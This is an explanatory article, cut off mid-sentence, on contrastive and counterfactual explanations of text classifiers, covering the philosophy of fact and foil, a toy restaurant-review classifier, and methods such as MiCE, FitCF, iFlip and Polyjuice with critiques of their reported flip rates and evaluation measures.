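# Contrastive explanations of text classifiers: which changes to a text flip the decision, and how to check them

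## Why this label and not another: the basic ideas

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text one label from a fixed list. Companies use classifiers to filter spam and to sort customer reviews into positive and negative. Most classifiers compute a score for each label and return the label with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two labels tie for the highest score. A text close to the boundary can cross it with a small change of wording.

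Many of the best classifiers are neural networks with millions or billions of parameters, and nobody can tell from those numbers why one review was labelled negative. A contrastive explanation identifies a small change to the text that would have changed the label. For example, if the reviewer had called the food fine instead of bland, the classifier would have returned "positive". The classifier that made the decision is called the explained model. A local explanation covers one decision on one text, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves over many texts. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of methods for explaining language-processing networks after training, adds a category between these two for explanations of a single label.

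### Fact and foil

The idea is older than machine learning. The philosopher David Lewis says in *Causal Explanation* that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. That history is enormous, so anyone explaining an event has to choose which parts of it to give.

People usually use a contrast to select an explanation. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research on explanation in philosophy and psychology, Miller (2017) argues that people ask "Why P rather than Q?", even when they leave Q unspoken. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller calls what happened (P) the fact and what did not happen (Q) the foil. For a classifier, the fact is the label the model gave and the foil is the alternative label.

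The explanation for a label depends on the foil, the alternative label it is compared with. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of arthropods into spiders, beetles, bees and flies. If it labels a picture "beetle", the animal's six legs explain why it didn't choose "spider", since spiders have eight, but not why it didn't choose "fly", since flies also have six. In Miller's simplified table of features, beetles differ from flies in having two eyes instead of five. Neither explanation lists everything that makes the animal a beetle, which is why Lipton thought contrastive questions were easier to answer than plain ones. A classifier with two labels has only one possible foil, but with more labels, someone has to say which foil they mean.

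Miller reports that Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber also recognize plain why-questions, which have no foil and which people ask out of curiosity about how a fact fits into the world. But after a surprise, people usually ask contrastive questions, and a surprising label is a common reason for wanting an explanation.

The foil is easily confused with the counterfactual. The foil is an outcome that did not occur, whereas a counterfactual, in Miller's usage, is a situation in which the cause did not occur. In the restaurant case, the foil is the label "positive", and the counterfactual is a review without the word "bland". That altered review is a counterfactual text.

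Lewis uses possible worlds, or ways things could have been, to explain what makes a statement about such an unreal situation true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true when some world with both A and C is closer to the actual world than any world with A and without C. (Lewis adds a special case for an impossible A.) Whether the statement is true therefore depends on what "closer" means. In one of Willard Quine's examples, cited in the same encyclopedia's entry on counterfactuals, Julius Caesar is in command in the Korean War, and the question is whether he would have used the atom bomb or catapults. Lewis concluded that the context, including the speaker's purposes, settles which possibilities count. Philosophers usually treat closeness as a weighted sum of different respects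 of similarity, and Kment, in *Counterfactuals and Explanation*, argues against the weights Lewis chose.

### The closest text with the other label

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) brought counterfactual explanation from philosophy to automated decisions. The proposal grew out of the debate over European data protection law. In its example, a bank tells a loan applicant that it refused her because her income was £30,000, and that with £45,000 she would have got the loan. She learns something about the decision that may give her grounds to contest it, and she knows what to change before she applies again, without the bank having to reveal how its program works.

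As a problem for a computer, the proposal reads:

x* = the x′ that minimises d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = y′

Here x is the original input, f is the explained model, y′ is the foil, and d is a distance function, which measures how far apart two inputs are. Lewis starts from a supposition and asks what would follow, whereas Wachter and colleagues fix the outcome and look for the nearest input x′ that produces it. In practice, they include the condition on the outcome in the quantity they minimise, λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), and raise the weight λ step by step until the model's output is close enough to y′.

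The distance function matters a great deal, even for tables of numbers. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They then looked for the smallest change to a student's data that would make the prediction exactly average. One student had a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48. With ordinary squared distance, the nearest solution was an exam score of 45.9 and a grade average of −1.6, which no student can have. When they divided each squared difference by the spread of its variable, the solution for the same student and network was an exam score of 33.1 and a grade average of 3.5. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) treats this as a general problem, because there is no meaningful way to convert between the scales of different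 features.

Text is harder still, because a sentence has no columns to rescale. Wachter and colleagues knew of one forerunner, by David Martens and Foster Provost, who deleted words from web pages until a classifier stopped labelling the pages "adult". Counting deleted words is one distance. Gilo and Markovitch (2024), in *A General Search-based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations*, let the user choose among several, and tested three:

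- the number of words that one must insert, delete or replace, divided by the length of the text;
- the angle between two lists of numbers with which a language model represents the two texts, as a stand-in for difference in meaning;
- the number of changes that turn one sentence's grammatical tree into the other's, again divided by length.

Counting changed words and measuring change in meaning can give very different distances between two texts. In one of their examples, "best punjabi food i've had" becomes "worst punjabi food i've had", which changes only one word but reverses the meaning. Neither distance is right in itself. Someone who wants to see which word tipped the decision has reason to count words, while someone who wants a review with similar content has reason to measure meaning.

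Researchers broadly agree that a good counterfactual text should be valid, minimal and plausible. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) gives a measure for each. Validity means that the explained model gives the altered text a different label, or the particular foil if someone has named one. The flip test checks this by running the model again on the altered text. Minimality, which the paper calls sparsity, means that the edit is close to the smallest one that would produce the required label change, under a stated distance. Plausibility means that the altered text reads like something a person might have written.

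### A classifier small enough to work by hand

Suppose a classifier of restaurant reviews gives weights to five words: bland −2, slow −1.5, fine 0, warm +1.5, superb +3. Every other word has a weight of 0. The classifier adds up the weights and returns "positive" if the sum is at least 0 and "negative" otherwise.

The review "The food was bland but the service was warm" scores −2 + 1.5 = −0.5, so its label is "negative". Changing "bland" to "fine" gives 0 + 1.5 = +1.5, and changing "warm" to "superb" gives −2 + 3 = +1. Either one-word edit flips the label, so there is more than one explanation of why the review was not labelled "positive".

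Only the flip test can show whether a counterfactual text is valid; reading it is not enough. Suppose that an editor, the person or program that writes the counterfactual text, changes "warm" to "outstanding". The review now sounds better, but "outstanding" is not among the five words, so the score falls to −2 and the label stays "negative".

The table adds a third candidate for the smallest valid edit and measures all three in different ways. The letter count is the minimum number of letters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to make the edit.

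| Edit | New score | Words changed | Letters changed | Shift in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bland → fine | +1.5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| warm → superb | +1 | 1 | 5 | 1.5 |
| bland → slow | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 |

All three edits change the same number of words, but "superb" changes the most letters. "Slow" shifts the score least, by a clear margin, and yields "The food was slow but the service was warm". That is a strange thing to write about food, and the text only just reaches the boundary. The smallest edit by this measure is therefore the least plausible. Gilo and Markovitch guard against both faults by requiring the model's probability for the foil to exceed a threshold and discarding any candidate that a language model rates as much less likely than the original text.

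With real classifiers too, the method that flips more labels can produce less natural text. McAleese and Keane compared five methods on a mid-sized neural classifier, using 1,000 texts from each of two collections. One method, CLOSS, uses the classifier's internal gradients, which indicate how strongly each possible replacement would move the output. It flipped the label for 96% of short film reviews and for 99% of items in a second task, where the classifier judges whether a sentence answers a question. The simpler version of another method, FIZLE, just instructs a language model, here GPT-4 Turbo, to write the edit, and it flipped 88% of the reviews and 42% of the items in the second task. FIZLE's texts were more natural in both tasks as measured by perplexity, which falls as a text becomes more predictable to a language model (277 against 489 on the reviews), so a fluent edit can be a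 poor guide to what the classifier responds to.

A valid edit shows that the decision depended on what changed, but not that the rest of the text was irrelevant. Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race played no part. Similarly, the edit from "bland" to "fine" leaves "warm" unchanged, but "warm" still contributed 1.5 points.

### Three things that look similar

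An adversarial example is a small change that flips the classifier's label but not the true label, the one a competent reader would give. If "bland" is misspelled as "blnad", the restaurant classifier no longer recognises the word, so the score rises to +1.5 and the label flips, although any reader would understand the review exactly as before. Wachter and colleagues regard searching for the smallest such change as essentially the same as searching for a counterfactual, and the formula above does not distinguish the two. Counterfactual explanations differ in their purpose and in having to be plausible. McAleese and Keane describe adversarial changes as ones meant to escape notice, whereas an explanation is useful only if the reader can see and understand the change.

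People build contrast sets by taking items from a test collection and making small edits that change the correct label, without consulting any model. Someone might change "The service was warm" to "The service was not warm". The correct label is now "negative", but the restaurant classifier has no weight for "not" and still returns "positive". The pair exposes an error, but it is not a contrastive explanation because the edit did not change the classifier's decision.

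Feature attribution gives each word in the text a score for its share in the decision. For the restaurant review, the scores are −2 for "bland", +1.5 for "warm" and 0 for the rest. These scores are correct, but they don't show which replacement would have been enough to flip the decision, which is the contrastive question. Any word with a weight of at least −1.5 would do in place of "bland". With a neural network, the scores themselves may also be unreliable. Many methods obtain them by fitting a simple model around one input, and Wachter and colleagues show that such local models can give widely varying estimates of a variable's importance, even when there is only one variable.

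### Words and concepts

An owner who asks why the classifier labeled the review negative may want to know whether the complaint about the food decided it, rather than the particular word "bland". That complaint is a concept, meaning a property of a text that a person can name and that many wordings can express, such as "tasteless", "needed salt" or "we left half of it". An explanation in concepts is shorter, carries over from one review to the next, and is closer to how people talk about reasons.

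A more abstract explanation is also easier to get wrong. Madsen and colleagues describe a trade-off in which more abstract explanations are typically easier to understand but may reflect the model's behaviour less well. For example, "It was negative because the reviewer complained about the food" is wrong for the restaurant classifier, which was responding to the single word "bland". The edit from "bland" to "fine" doesn't reveal the error because it removes both the word and the complaint. Finding it takes a second wording of the same complaint. "The food was tasteless but the service was warm" still complains about the food, but it scores +1.5 and gets the label "positive".

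## MiCE and iFlip: searching for the smallest rewording that flips the label

You can find the smallest edits that flip the five-word restaurant classifier's label by hand, but with a neural network there are too many possible edits to try them all. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, a 230-word film review allows almost seven million one-word replacements and about 24 trillion two-word ones. A practical method therefore has to select promising edits and run the flip test on those.

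MiCE (Minimal Contrastive Editing) uses a language model to propose rewordings. In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2021) first train this model, the editor, to write words that suit a given label. They then use it to search for a small edit that changes the decision of the classifier being explained.

### Training an editor to write for a label

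The editor is T5, a language model that can fill gaps in a text. Given "The food was ___ but the service was warm", T5 ordinarily fills the gap with words that often appear in such a context, which could be praise or complaint. MiCE needs an editor that writes praise when the foil is "positive" and complaint when it is "negative".

To train it, Ross and colleagues take a text with its label and work out which tokens (words or pieces of words) matter most for that label. The explained model represents token i as a list of numbers e_i1, e_i2 and so on, and from these it computes a score s for the label. The importance of the token is

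g_i = Σ_j |∂s/∂e_ij|

This value is large if a slight change in the token's numbers would change the score a lot. The program hides the tokens with the largest values, replacing each run of neighbouring hidden tokens with one gap, and writes the label in front of the text. T5 then learns to restore the missing words. The label helps it guess them because they are the words most closely tied to the label. The share of hidden tokens varies at random between 20% and 55%.

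The label in front can be the true label or the explained model's prediction. Using the prediction worked about equally well, and it suits someone with no labelled data.

### The search

For a new text, someone first has to choose the foil, which in the experiments was the label with the second-highest probability. The program writes the foil in front of the text, hides the tokens with the largest gradients, and has T5 fill the gaps 15 times. Each filling is a candidate edit, and the model being explained labels all of them.

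If MiCE hides too little text, no filling flips the label, and if it hides too much, the edit is larger than necessary. It therefore chooses how much to hide with a four-step binary search between 0% and 55% of the tokens. If the first step hides 27.5%, half the maximum, the second hides 13.75% after a flip or 41.25% after a failure. When no candidate gets the foil as its label, MiCE keeps the three with the highest probability for the foil and edits them again, for up to three rounds. It stops once a candidate flips the label. If several do, Ross and colleagues report the smallest edit.

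In the restaurant review, the first gap would probably fall on "bland", which has the largest weight. With "positive" in front of the text, T5 might fill the gap with "fine", which would flip the label and end the search. If the gap fell on "warm" instead and T5 filled it with "friendly", which is not one of the classifier's five words, the label would stay "negative" and the program would hide more of the text.

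The search takes a lot of computing. The first round produces 60 candidates and each later round produces 180. An edit to a film review took about 15 seconds on average. The method also needs the explained model's gradients, so people who can only submit texts and see the labels can't use it.

### What MiCE achieved

Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on three classifiers, all built on the language model RoBERTa-large. The first sorts film reviews from IMDb into positive and negative, with 95.9% accuracy. The second sorts posts from internet newsgroups into six topics (85.3%). The third answers multiple-choice questions about passages from RACE, a collection of reading exams, with the answer options as labels (84%). The table gives the results for the editor trained on the labels the classifiers predicted.

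| Task | Texts | Flip rate | Words changed, as a share of the original length | Fluency (1 = like the original) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 5,000 | 100% | 17.3% | 0.981 |
| Newsgroups | 7,307 | 99.2% | 26.1% | 0.968 |
| RACE | 4,934 | 91.5% | 33.1% | 0.981 |

MiCE's high flip rates are little evidence of how good its editor is, because the search tries so many candidates that some edit will nearly always work. When Ross and colleagues skipped the training and searched with ordinary T5, the flip rate on IMDb was still 99.5%. The training made the edits smaller, since ordinary T5 had to change 36% of the words. Showing the editor the label mattered just as much. Without labels in either stage, MiCE flipped 99.4% of the reviews but changed 36.9% of the words. A weaker editor clearly lowered the flip rate only on RACE, where it dropped from 91.5% to 79.9% when the training gaps fell on random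 words instead of important ones.

Even the best figure in the table, 17.3%, amounts to about forty words in a 230-word review, far more than the one-word change from "bland" to "fine".

The fluency figures also need some caution. Ross and colleagues hid each token in turn, measured how badly a language model predicted it, and divided the result for the edited text by the result for the original. The language model and the editor were both T5 models of the same size, so the measure probably favours text that T5 wrote.

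They also compared MiCE's edits with human edits from a contrast set of IMDb reviews, using the 76 reviews for which the human edit had changed both the correct label and the classifier's label. People changed 14.9% of the words on average and MiCE changed 17.9%. The fluency values were 1.01 for people and 0.949 for MiCE, so MiCE's edited reviews were more predictable under T5 than the originals. MiCE changed only about 30% of the original tokens that people changed.

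Ross and colleagues take this to suggest that one text may have several informative edits. That is plausible, and the restaurant review already had at least three. But people edited to change the review's meaning, while MiCE's edits were meant to change the classifier's output, so there was no particular reason for the two to agree.

### Two errors that the edits exposed

In one RACE passage, George takes his friend Mark up in his small plane and does tricks. Afterwards, Mark thanks him for "those two trips", and explains that he means his first and his last. Asked how many times Mark went up, the classifier answered "twice" instead of "only once". With "only once" as the foil, MiCE edited the last few sentences, changing "two trips" to "tricks" and having Mark speak of a single flight. The classifier then gave the right answer.

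This can show a developer where in the passage the problem is. Ross and colleagues add that the classifier may be unable to handle non-literal language. They are right to offer this as a hypothesis to investigate, since the edit changed several phrases at once and concerns a single joke.

The evidence for the other error is stronger. A reviewer praised a film at length and ended with the rating 7/10. MiCE changed only the rating, to 4/10, and the label went from positive to negative. Changing the rating was therefore enough to flip this decision.

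To check whether this happened beyond one review, Ross and colleagues took 902 reviews with very small edits (a minimality value of 0.05) and counted which tokens MiCE removed or inserted more often than their ordinary frequency would predict. When the foil was "positive", the tokens it removed most disproportionately included "4/10" and "4", along with "ridiculous", "horrible" and "predictable". When the foil was "negative", the top removals were "10/10", "8/10", "7/10" and "9", and the insertions included "1" and "4". They conclude that the classifier may ignore a review's content when the review contains a rating.

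This is a good use of local explanations, because a pattern across many of them points to a fault in the model as a whole. The pattern doesn't show how often the classifier ignores the content, but one could measure that by changing only the rating in many reviews and counting the flips.

### Language models as editors

MiCE trains a new editor for every task. Large general-purpose language models seemed to make that unnecessary, since they can be told to rewrite a review so that it becomes negative. The 2024 comparison by McAleese and Keane, which included CLOSS and FIZLE, shows the advantages and drawbacks of this approach at the time. The classifier was a fine-tuned BERT language model, and the two tasks used short film reviews and questions paired with possible answers. Similarity ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher for smaller edits.

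| Method | How it finds the edit | Flip rate, reviews | Flip rate, question pairs | Similarity, reviews | Similarity, question pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | gradients choose replacements from the whole vocabulary | 63% | 88% | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| CLOSS | gradients choose among replacements that a language model rates as plausible | 96% | 99% | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Polyjuice | a small language model trained on pairs of original and altered sentences | 35% | 39% | 0.53 | 0.69 |
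| FIZLE, simple | GPT-4 Turbo with an instruction | 88% | 42% | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| FIZLE, guided | GPT-4 Turbo first names the important words | 85% | 26% | 0.72 | 0.85 |

McAleese and Keane attribute the success of CLOSS to its access to the classifier's gradients. That is probably part of the explanation, but CLOSS also uses the classifier to search through combinations of replacements, while FIZLE writes an edit without any information from the classifier. The gap on the question pairs therefore reflects both knowing where to edit and being able to try again.

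This comparison's ranking is out of date because it leaves out MiCE and uses a language model that is now several generations old. McAleese and Keane's recommendation has lasted better. They proposed combining the fluent writing of language models with the older methods' information about the classifier, and two later methods do this in different ways.

### FitCF: hints and examples in the prompt

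The guided version of FIZLE did worse than the simple one, and Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) report a likely reason in *FITCF*. They ran FIZLE with Llama3-8B, a fairly small language model, on AG News, a collection of news items in four categories (world, sports, business, and science and technology). For 64.5% of the items, the model's list of important words included words that were not in the text.

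To fix this, they take the important words from a classifier. A BERT classifier labels the text, and a feature attribution method scores the words. The language model then gets the text, the label and the highest-scoring words in a prompt, and writes the edit. This simple version is called ZeroCF.

FitCF adds worked examples to the prompt. The program groups the collection's texts by similarity, picks texts near the centre of each group, and has ZeroCF write an edit for each. BERT then labels the edited texts, and the program discards those whose label has not changed. The final prompt contains the remaining examples (ten for AG News, eight for short film reviews), the new text and its important words.

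The examples made a considerable difference to the flip rate. With the largest of the three language models, Qwen2.5-72B, FIZLE flipped 21.5% of the AG News items, while FitCF flipped between 39% and 77%, depending on the attribution method. When Wang and colleagues halved the number of examples, the rate fell to between 13.5% and 18%. Leaving out the check on the examples also lowered the rate every time, in one case from 77% to 34%. FitCF's flip rate was not always higher than ZeroCF's, although Wang and colleagues say that FitCF consistently outperforms ZeroCF. On AG News with Llama3-8B, ZeroCF reached 98% with one attribution method, and FitCF never got above 96%.

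A more serious problem with these numbers, for anyone who wants an explanation, is that BERT never labels the final edit. BERT supplies the important words and checks the examples, but Wang and colleagues used the language model that wrote the edit to classify it. A flip rate of 96% therefore means that the language model nearly always gave its own edit a new label. It is unclear which model's decision such an edit explains. If it is BERT's, the edit has not passed a flip test.

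### iFlip: write, test and try again

Two of the FitCF researchers took part in a method that puts the test back. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, call it iFlip. A language model G writes the edit, and the explained model f, again a BERT classifier in the main experiments, decides whether it is good enough. If y is the original label and y′ the foil, the first attempt is

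x₀ = G(x, y, y′)

If f(x₀) = y′, the loop ends and returns x₀. Otherwise G gets the original text, its failed attempt and a piece of feedback F_k, and writes again:

x_k = G(x, x_{k−1}, y, y′, F_k)

This goes on until an attempt gets the foil as its label or the limit of five iterations is reached.

One AG News item reports that the mining company Gold Fields has won an appeal in its fight against a hostile $7.1 billion takeover. BERT labelled it "business", and the foil was "world". In its first attempt, the language model wrote that Gold Fields had won a "global appeal to address international concerns" and added alarm at the United Nations, but BERT still returned "business". After a round of feedback, the language model removed the rival company and wrote about a worldwide discussion of what mining operations mean for international stability, and BERT returned "world".

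The loop worked as intended, but the result is a poor explanation. The rewording removed nearly everything about the takeover, so a reader learns only that BERT would label a different story differently, and can't easily tell which of the many changes mattered.

Wang and colleagues compared three kinds of feedback for iFlip, and a combination of them:

- **Confidence** is the probability that BERT gives to the label it has just returned.
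- **Word attributions** list the words that most influenced BERT, according to one of four methods.
- **Criticism in words** comes from the language model itself, which comments on its own attempt and suggests improvements before it rewrites.

The experiments covered IMDb, AG News and SNLI. Each SNLI item pairs a premise sentence with a hypothesis sentence, and the classifier labels whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The editor may rewrite one of the two. Besides FIZLE, the baselines were CGG, which puts important words into a prompt with examples, and Causal What-Ifs, in which a language model revises its own edits without outside feedback. The table shows the flip rates with LLaMA3.3-70B as the editor. The numbers in brackets are scores for similarity in meaning between the edit and the original, computed by another language model, with a maximum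 of 1.

| Method | IMDb | AG News | SNLI, premise | SNLI, hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGG | 88.7% (0.87) | 52.6% (0.69) | 30.7% (0.85) | 27.1% (0.94) |
| FIZLE | 92.4% (0.87) | 41.6% (0.71) | 40.2% (0.90) | 53.4% (0.93) |
| Causal What-Ifs | 92.2% (0.79) | 63.6% (0.46) | 37.2% (0.82) | 42.0% (0.90) |
| iFlip, confidence | 99.6% (0.88) | 89.0% (0.47) | 58.0% (0.76) | 64.2% (0.84) |
| iFlip, criticism in words | 99.6% (0.90) | 90.0% (0.53) | 56.6% (0.82) | 68.0% (0.86) |
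| iFlip, combined | 100% (0.90) | 97.5% (0.46) | 59.2% (0.86) | 60.2% (0.93) |

iFlip flips more labels than its rivals on every task. On AG News it pays for this with much larger departures from the original, and the Gold Fields story is an example. Criticism in words was on average the best single kind of feedback. It was also slow. With the smallest editor, OLMo2-7B, the AG News run took 17.9 hours with criticism and 7.3 hours with confidence.

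The flip rates outside IMDb are somewhat inflated because Wang and colleagues count any change of label as a flip, even though the loop stops only at the foil. In one SNLI item, the premise describes a girl pushing a scooter over grass and the hypothesis reads "The girl is outside." BERT classified the premise as neither implying nor contradicting the hypothesis, and the foil was "contradiction". After several attempts, the edited premise had the girl riding her scooter indoors, and BERT returned "entailment", meaning that the premise implies the hypothesis. The edit reveals a striking mistake by BERT, but it doesn't explain why the original label was not "contradiction". The distinction makes no difference on IMDb, which has only two labels.

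### Does the feedback matter?

A control experiment with OLMo2-7B suggests that iFlip's results are not due to the feedback. Wang and colleagues ran the same loop without feedback, so that the language model simply tried again, and also with randomly chosen words in place of the important ones.

| Feedback | IMDb | AG News | SNLI, premise | SNLI, hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 74.2% | 50.8% | 77.8% |
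| Random words | 97.0% | 79.4% | 67.2% | 76.4% |
| Important words (SHAP, one of the four attribution methods) | 96.8% | 80.2% | 58.7% | 76.0% |
| Confidence | 96.4% | 78.4% | 66.0% | 82.6% |
| Criticism in words | 98.4% | 73.5% | 63.8% | 77.0% |

Trying again without feedback already gets most of the flips. On AG News it reaches a flip rate of 74.2%, compared with 30.8% for FIZLE with the same editor. Random words work about as well as important ones, and on SNLI premises they work better than any genuine feedback. Wang and colleagues conclude that feedback generally improves the flip rate, and it does for the premises. Since random words work equally well, though, the improvement does not come from information about the classifier. The feedback may just push the language model towards a different attempt.

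On IMDb, the loop rarely runs. It averaged 0.13 further attempts with OLMo2-7B and 0.01 with LLaMA3.3-70B, so nearly all first attempts succeeded. FIZLE also makes one attempt, but with OLMo2-7B it flipped only 58.5% of the reviews. The difference must come mostly from how the two methods word their instructions.

Stopping in time clearly matters. When Wang and colleagues kept the loop running after a successful edit, later attempts often undid it. With confidence as feedback, the flip rate fell from 96.4% to 67.7% on IMDb and from 66% to 34% on SNLI premises. They take this as a reason not to look for a smaller edit once one works, but a program can save the successful edit while it searches and return to it if later attempts fail.

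One of Wang and colleagues' examples raises a doubt about the flip test. The same pair of sentences appears word for word in five successive rounds, yet BERT's label switches between "neutral" and "contradiction". They see this as instability near the decision boundary, but a fixed classifier should give the same text the same label however close it is to the boundary. Either the texts differed in a way the example doesn't show, or the test was not fully repeatable. Running each accepted edit a second time would be a simple precaution.

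### What people thought of the edits

Three people rated edits to ten AG News items on scales from 1 to 6. They compared edits from FIZLE, CGG and the version of iFlip that uses criticism in words.

| Question | CGG | FIZLE | iFlip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the edit sufficiently explain the outcome? | 2.83 | 3.27 | 5.10 |
| Does it show how to reach a different outcome? | 2.67 | 2.93 | 5.13 |
| Is the change realistic and practicable? | 2.80 | 3.40 | 4.83 |

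The differences are large and the raters mostly agreed with each other, but the study is very small, and Wang and colleagues present it only as complementary evidence. Raters were also told to give low marks to edits that leave the article's topic essentially unchanged. CGG and FIZLE flip far fewer AG News labels than iFlip does, so the ratings partly measure the flip rate again. High marks also don't show that an edit gave the raters accurate information about BERT, since a complete rewrite into a sports report is a very convincing explanation of the label "sports" whatever BERT was responding to.

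Wang and colleagues found further evidence of this when they gave edits that iFlip had written for BERT to a different classifier, based on RoBERTa. With LLaMA3.3-70B and criticism in words, 94.2% of the IMDb edits and 78.2% of the AG News edits flipped that classifier too. This suggests that the edits are good, since they evidently don't just exploit oddities of BERT. But we learn little about how BERT works from an edit that would flip any competent classifier. MiCE's change from 7/10 to 4/10 was informative because a competent reader would not have changed the verdict.

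### What passing the flip test guarantees

When MiCE or iFlip accepts an edit, the explained model has already assigned the foil label to the edited text. This is true regardless of how good the editor, gradients or feedback are, because they only determine which edits the program tries. An editor that has no information about the classifier can still produce valid edits if it gets enough attempts, which is why ordinary T5 did so well on IMDb.

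The guarantee does not ensure that an edit is the smallest possible. Ross and colleagues describe a modest standard, under which an edit is minimal if no part of it would flip the label on its own, and say that MiCE's edits don't necessarily meet it. Suppose an editor changes the restaurant review to "The food was fine but the service was superb". The edit is valid, with a score of +3. But undoing the change to "superb" still leaves a score of +1.5, so half of the edit was unnecessary.

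Removing unnecessary changes is easy in a two-word edit, but a forty-word edit has about a trillion possible subsets of changes. A program could undo the changes one at a time, keeping each reversal that preserves the new label. No single change could then be removed from the resulting edit without losing that label, though removing two together might still preserve it.

Even if an edit fully meets the standard, a smaller edit elsewhere in the text might meet it too. MiCE always starts with the tokens that have the largest gradients, so it never tries changing only a word further down the list, even when that would be the best edit. A gradient describes the effect of a very slight change in a token's numbers, but replacing a word changes them much more. iFlip's instructions ask for minimal changes, but it does nothing else to find the smallest edit and takes the first one that works.

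It is also unknown which of the two methods produces smaller edits. Wang and colleagues did not test MiCE. They measure the size of iFlip's edits by how similar the edited text is in meaning to the original, while Ross and colleagues count changed words, and these measures can rank the same edits differently.

A failed search proves even less, because there may well be a short edit that it missed. In one SNLI item, the premise is that a ballerina stands on the toes of one foot, and the hypothesis is that she hates this. BERT returned "contradiction", and the foil was "neutral". In five attempts, the language model wrote increasingly elaborate sentences that moved her to a studio above a busy city, a packed theatre, a park at sunrise, a city stage and a beach, but the label never changed. When the search fails, someone who asked why BERT did not answer "neutral" gets no explanation. With LLaMA3.3-70B,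 it failed for at least two in five of the SNLI premises.

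## Polyjuice and MiCE under test: what a flipped label leaves open

MiCE and iFlip generate edits for a particular classifier and test them on it, while Polyjuice generates edits without using any classifier. Both approaches produce edits that flip labels, and researchers have since tested Polyjuice and MiCE on other qualities. It is harder to determine how much we can learn from a flipped label about the reasons for the original decision.

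### An editor that works without the classifier

For *Polyjuice*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) trained the small language model GPT-2 on about 186,000 pairs of similar sentences, each labelled with one of eight control codes that name a type of change. Given "A dog is embraced by the woman", the negation code produces "A dog is not embraced by the woman", and the quantifier code produces "Three dogs are embraced by the woman". The other six codes cover swapping phrases around, replacing a word, replacing a short phrase, inserting, deleting and restructuring. Users can also put blanks in the sentence to mark where the change should go. If they specify neither a code nor a location, Polyjuice chooses both.

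To explain a decision with Polyjuice, a user generates a batch of edits, runs the classifier on them and keeps the useful ones. Madsen and colleagues criticize Polyjuice for using the classifier only to filter finished edits, so it can easily miss an edit that the classifier's gradients would have pointed to.

Polyjuice also supplies edits that leave the label unchanged, and Wu and colleagues consider these equally important. In their example, a classifier returns "positive" for both "It is great for kids" and the edited version, "It is great for no one". A program that searches only for flips would miss this mistake.

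### Do the edits resemble real reviews?

A classifier learns from real texts, so its label for a very unusual text may be almost arbitrary. El Zini and Awad (2022), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, therefore tested whether edits from Polyjuice and MiCE resemble real reviews and whether similar reviews get similar edits. They call this faithfulness, though it doesn't measure whether an explanation matches what drives the model. They adapted three measures from work on other kinds of data.

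**Proximity** is meant to show whether the edit is close to a real text with the foil label. The formula is

P(x_cf) = d(x, x_cf) / min d(x, x_gt)

where x is the original, x_cf the edit, and x_gt ranges over the real texts with the foil label. This formula doesn't match the description. It compares the size of the edit with the distance from the original to the nearest real text, and never measures how far the edit is from any real text with the foil label. "The food was slow but the service was warm" is one word away from the restaurant review, so it gets a low value, however little it resembles a real positive review. El Zini and Awad also use a second measure of proximity that does look at the edit's surroundings. It counts an edit as an outlier if the real reviews nearest to it, k in number, are too thinly spread.

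**Connectedness** requires a chain of texts between two texts, in which each step is shorter than some ε and the classifier gives every text the same label. El Zini and Awad describe the chain as running from the original to the edit. Taken literally, this would rule out every valid edit, because a valid edit's label differs from the original's. The measure makes sense if the chain runs from the edit to a real text with the foil label. An edit without such a chain is in an isolated region that the classifier labels as the foil.

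**Stability** means that similar inputs get similar edits. For every text x′ within a small distance of x, the ratio d(x′_cf, x_cf) / d(x, x′) must stay below a fixed bound. If an editor changes "bland" to "fine" in the restaurant review, it should make much the same change when the review begins "The meal" instead of "The food".

El Zini and Awad trained both editors on IMDb film reviews and tested them on 977 restaurant reviews. Most of Polyjuice's proximity values were below 0.2, and MiCE's tended to be higher. It is hard to tell which editor this favours, because El Zini and Awad define d in the proximity formula as a distance but say they compute it as cosine similarity, which rises as texts get closer. The outlier results depended on the number of neighbours. With few neighbours, many edits counted as outliers, especially Polyjuice's. With more, Polyjuice had almost none and MiCE still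 had some.

Only about half of the edits by Polyjuice and MiCE were connected under the strictest setting, with little difference between the two editors. Both were reasonably stable, Polyjuice somewhat more so. El Zini and Awad then reworded the reviews slightly, keeping their meaning, and ran the editors again. Polyjuice's edits resembled real reviews as much as before, but MiCE's resembled them less.

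El Zini and Awad credit Polyjuice's better results to its use of latent representations, the lists of numbers in which a language model encodes a text. The experiment can't show that, because the two editors differ in many other ways and T5, the model MiCE uses, also encodes texts this way. The measurement may also favour Polyjuice, because Polyjuice is a version of GPT-2, which they name as an example of the models they use to measure distance.

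Even perfect scores on all three measures would not show why the classifier made its decision. An edited restaurant review can read naturally and flip the label, and a stable editor can consistently pick out a word, even if that word was not the reason for the original decision.

### Sending the edit back

A different test asks whether an editor really finds small edits. Nobody knows the smallest edit for a long review, so there is usually nothing to compare with. Filandrianos, Dervakos and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactuals of Counterfactuals*, found a way round this by giving the edited text back to the editor. If an editor f turns a positive review x into a negative one, f(x), it can then try to make f(x) positive again. One correct answer is already known, namely the original review. The way back should therefore be no longer than the way out, and any excess is what they call inconsistency:

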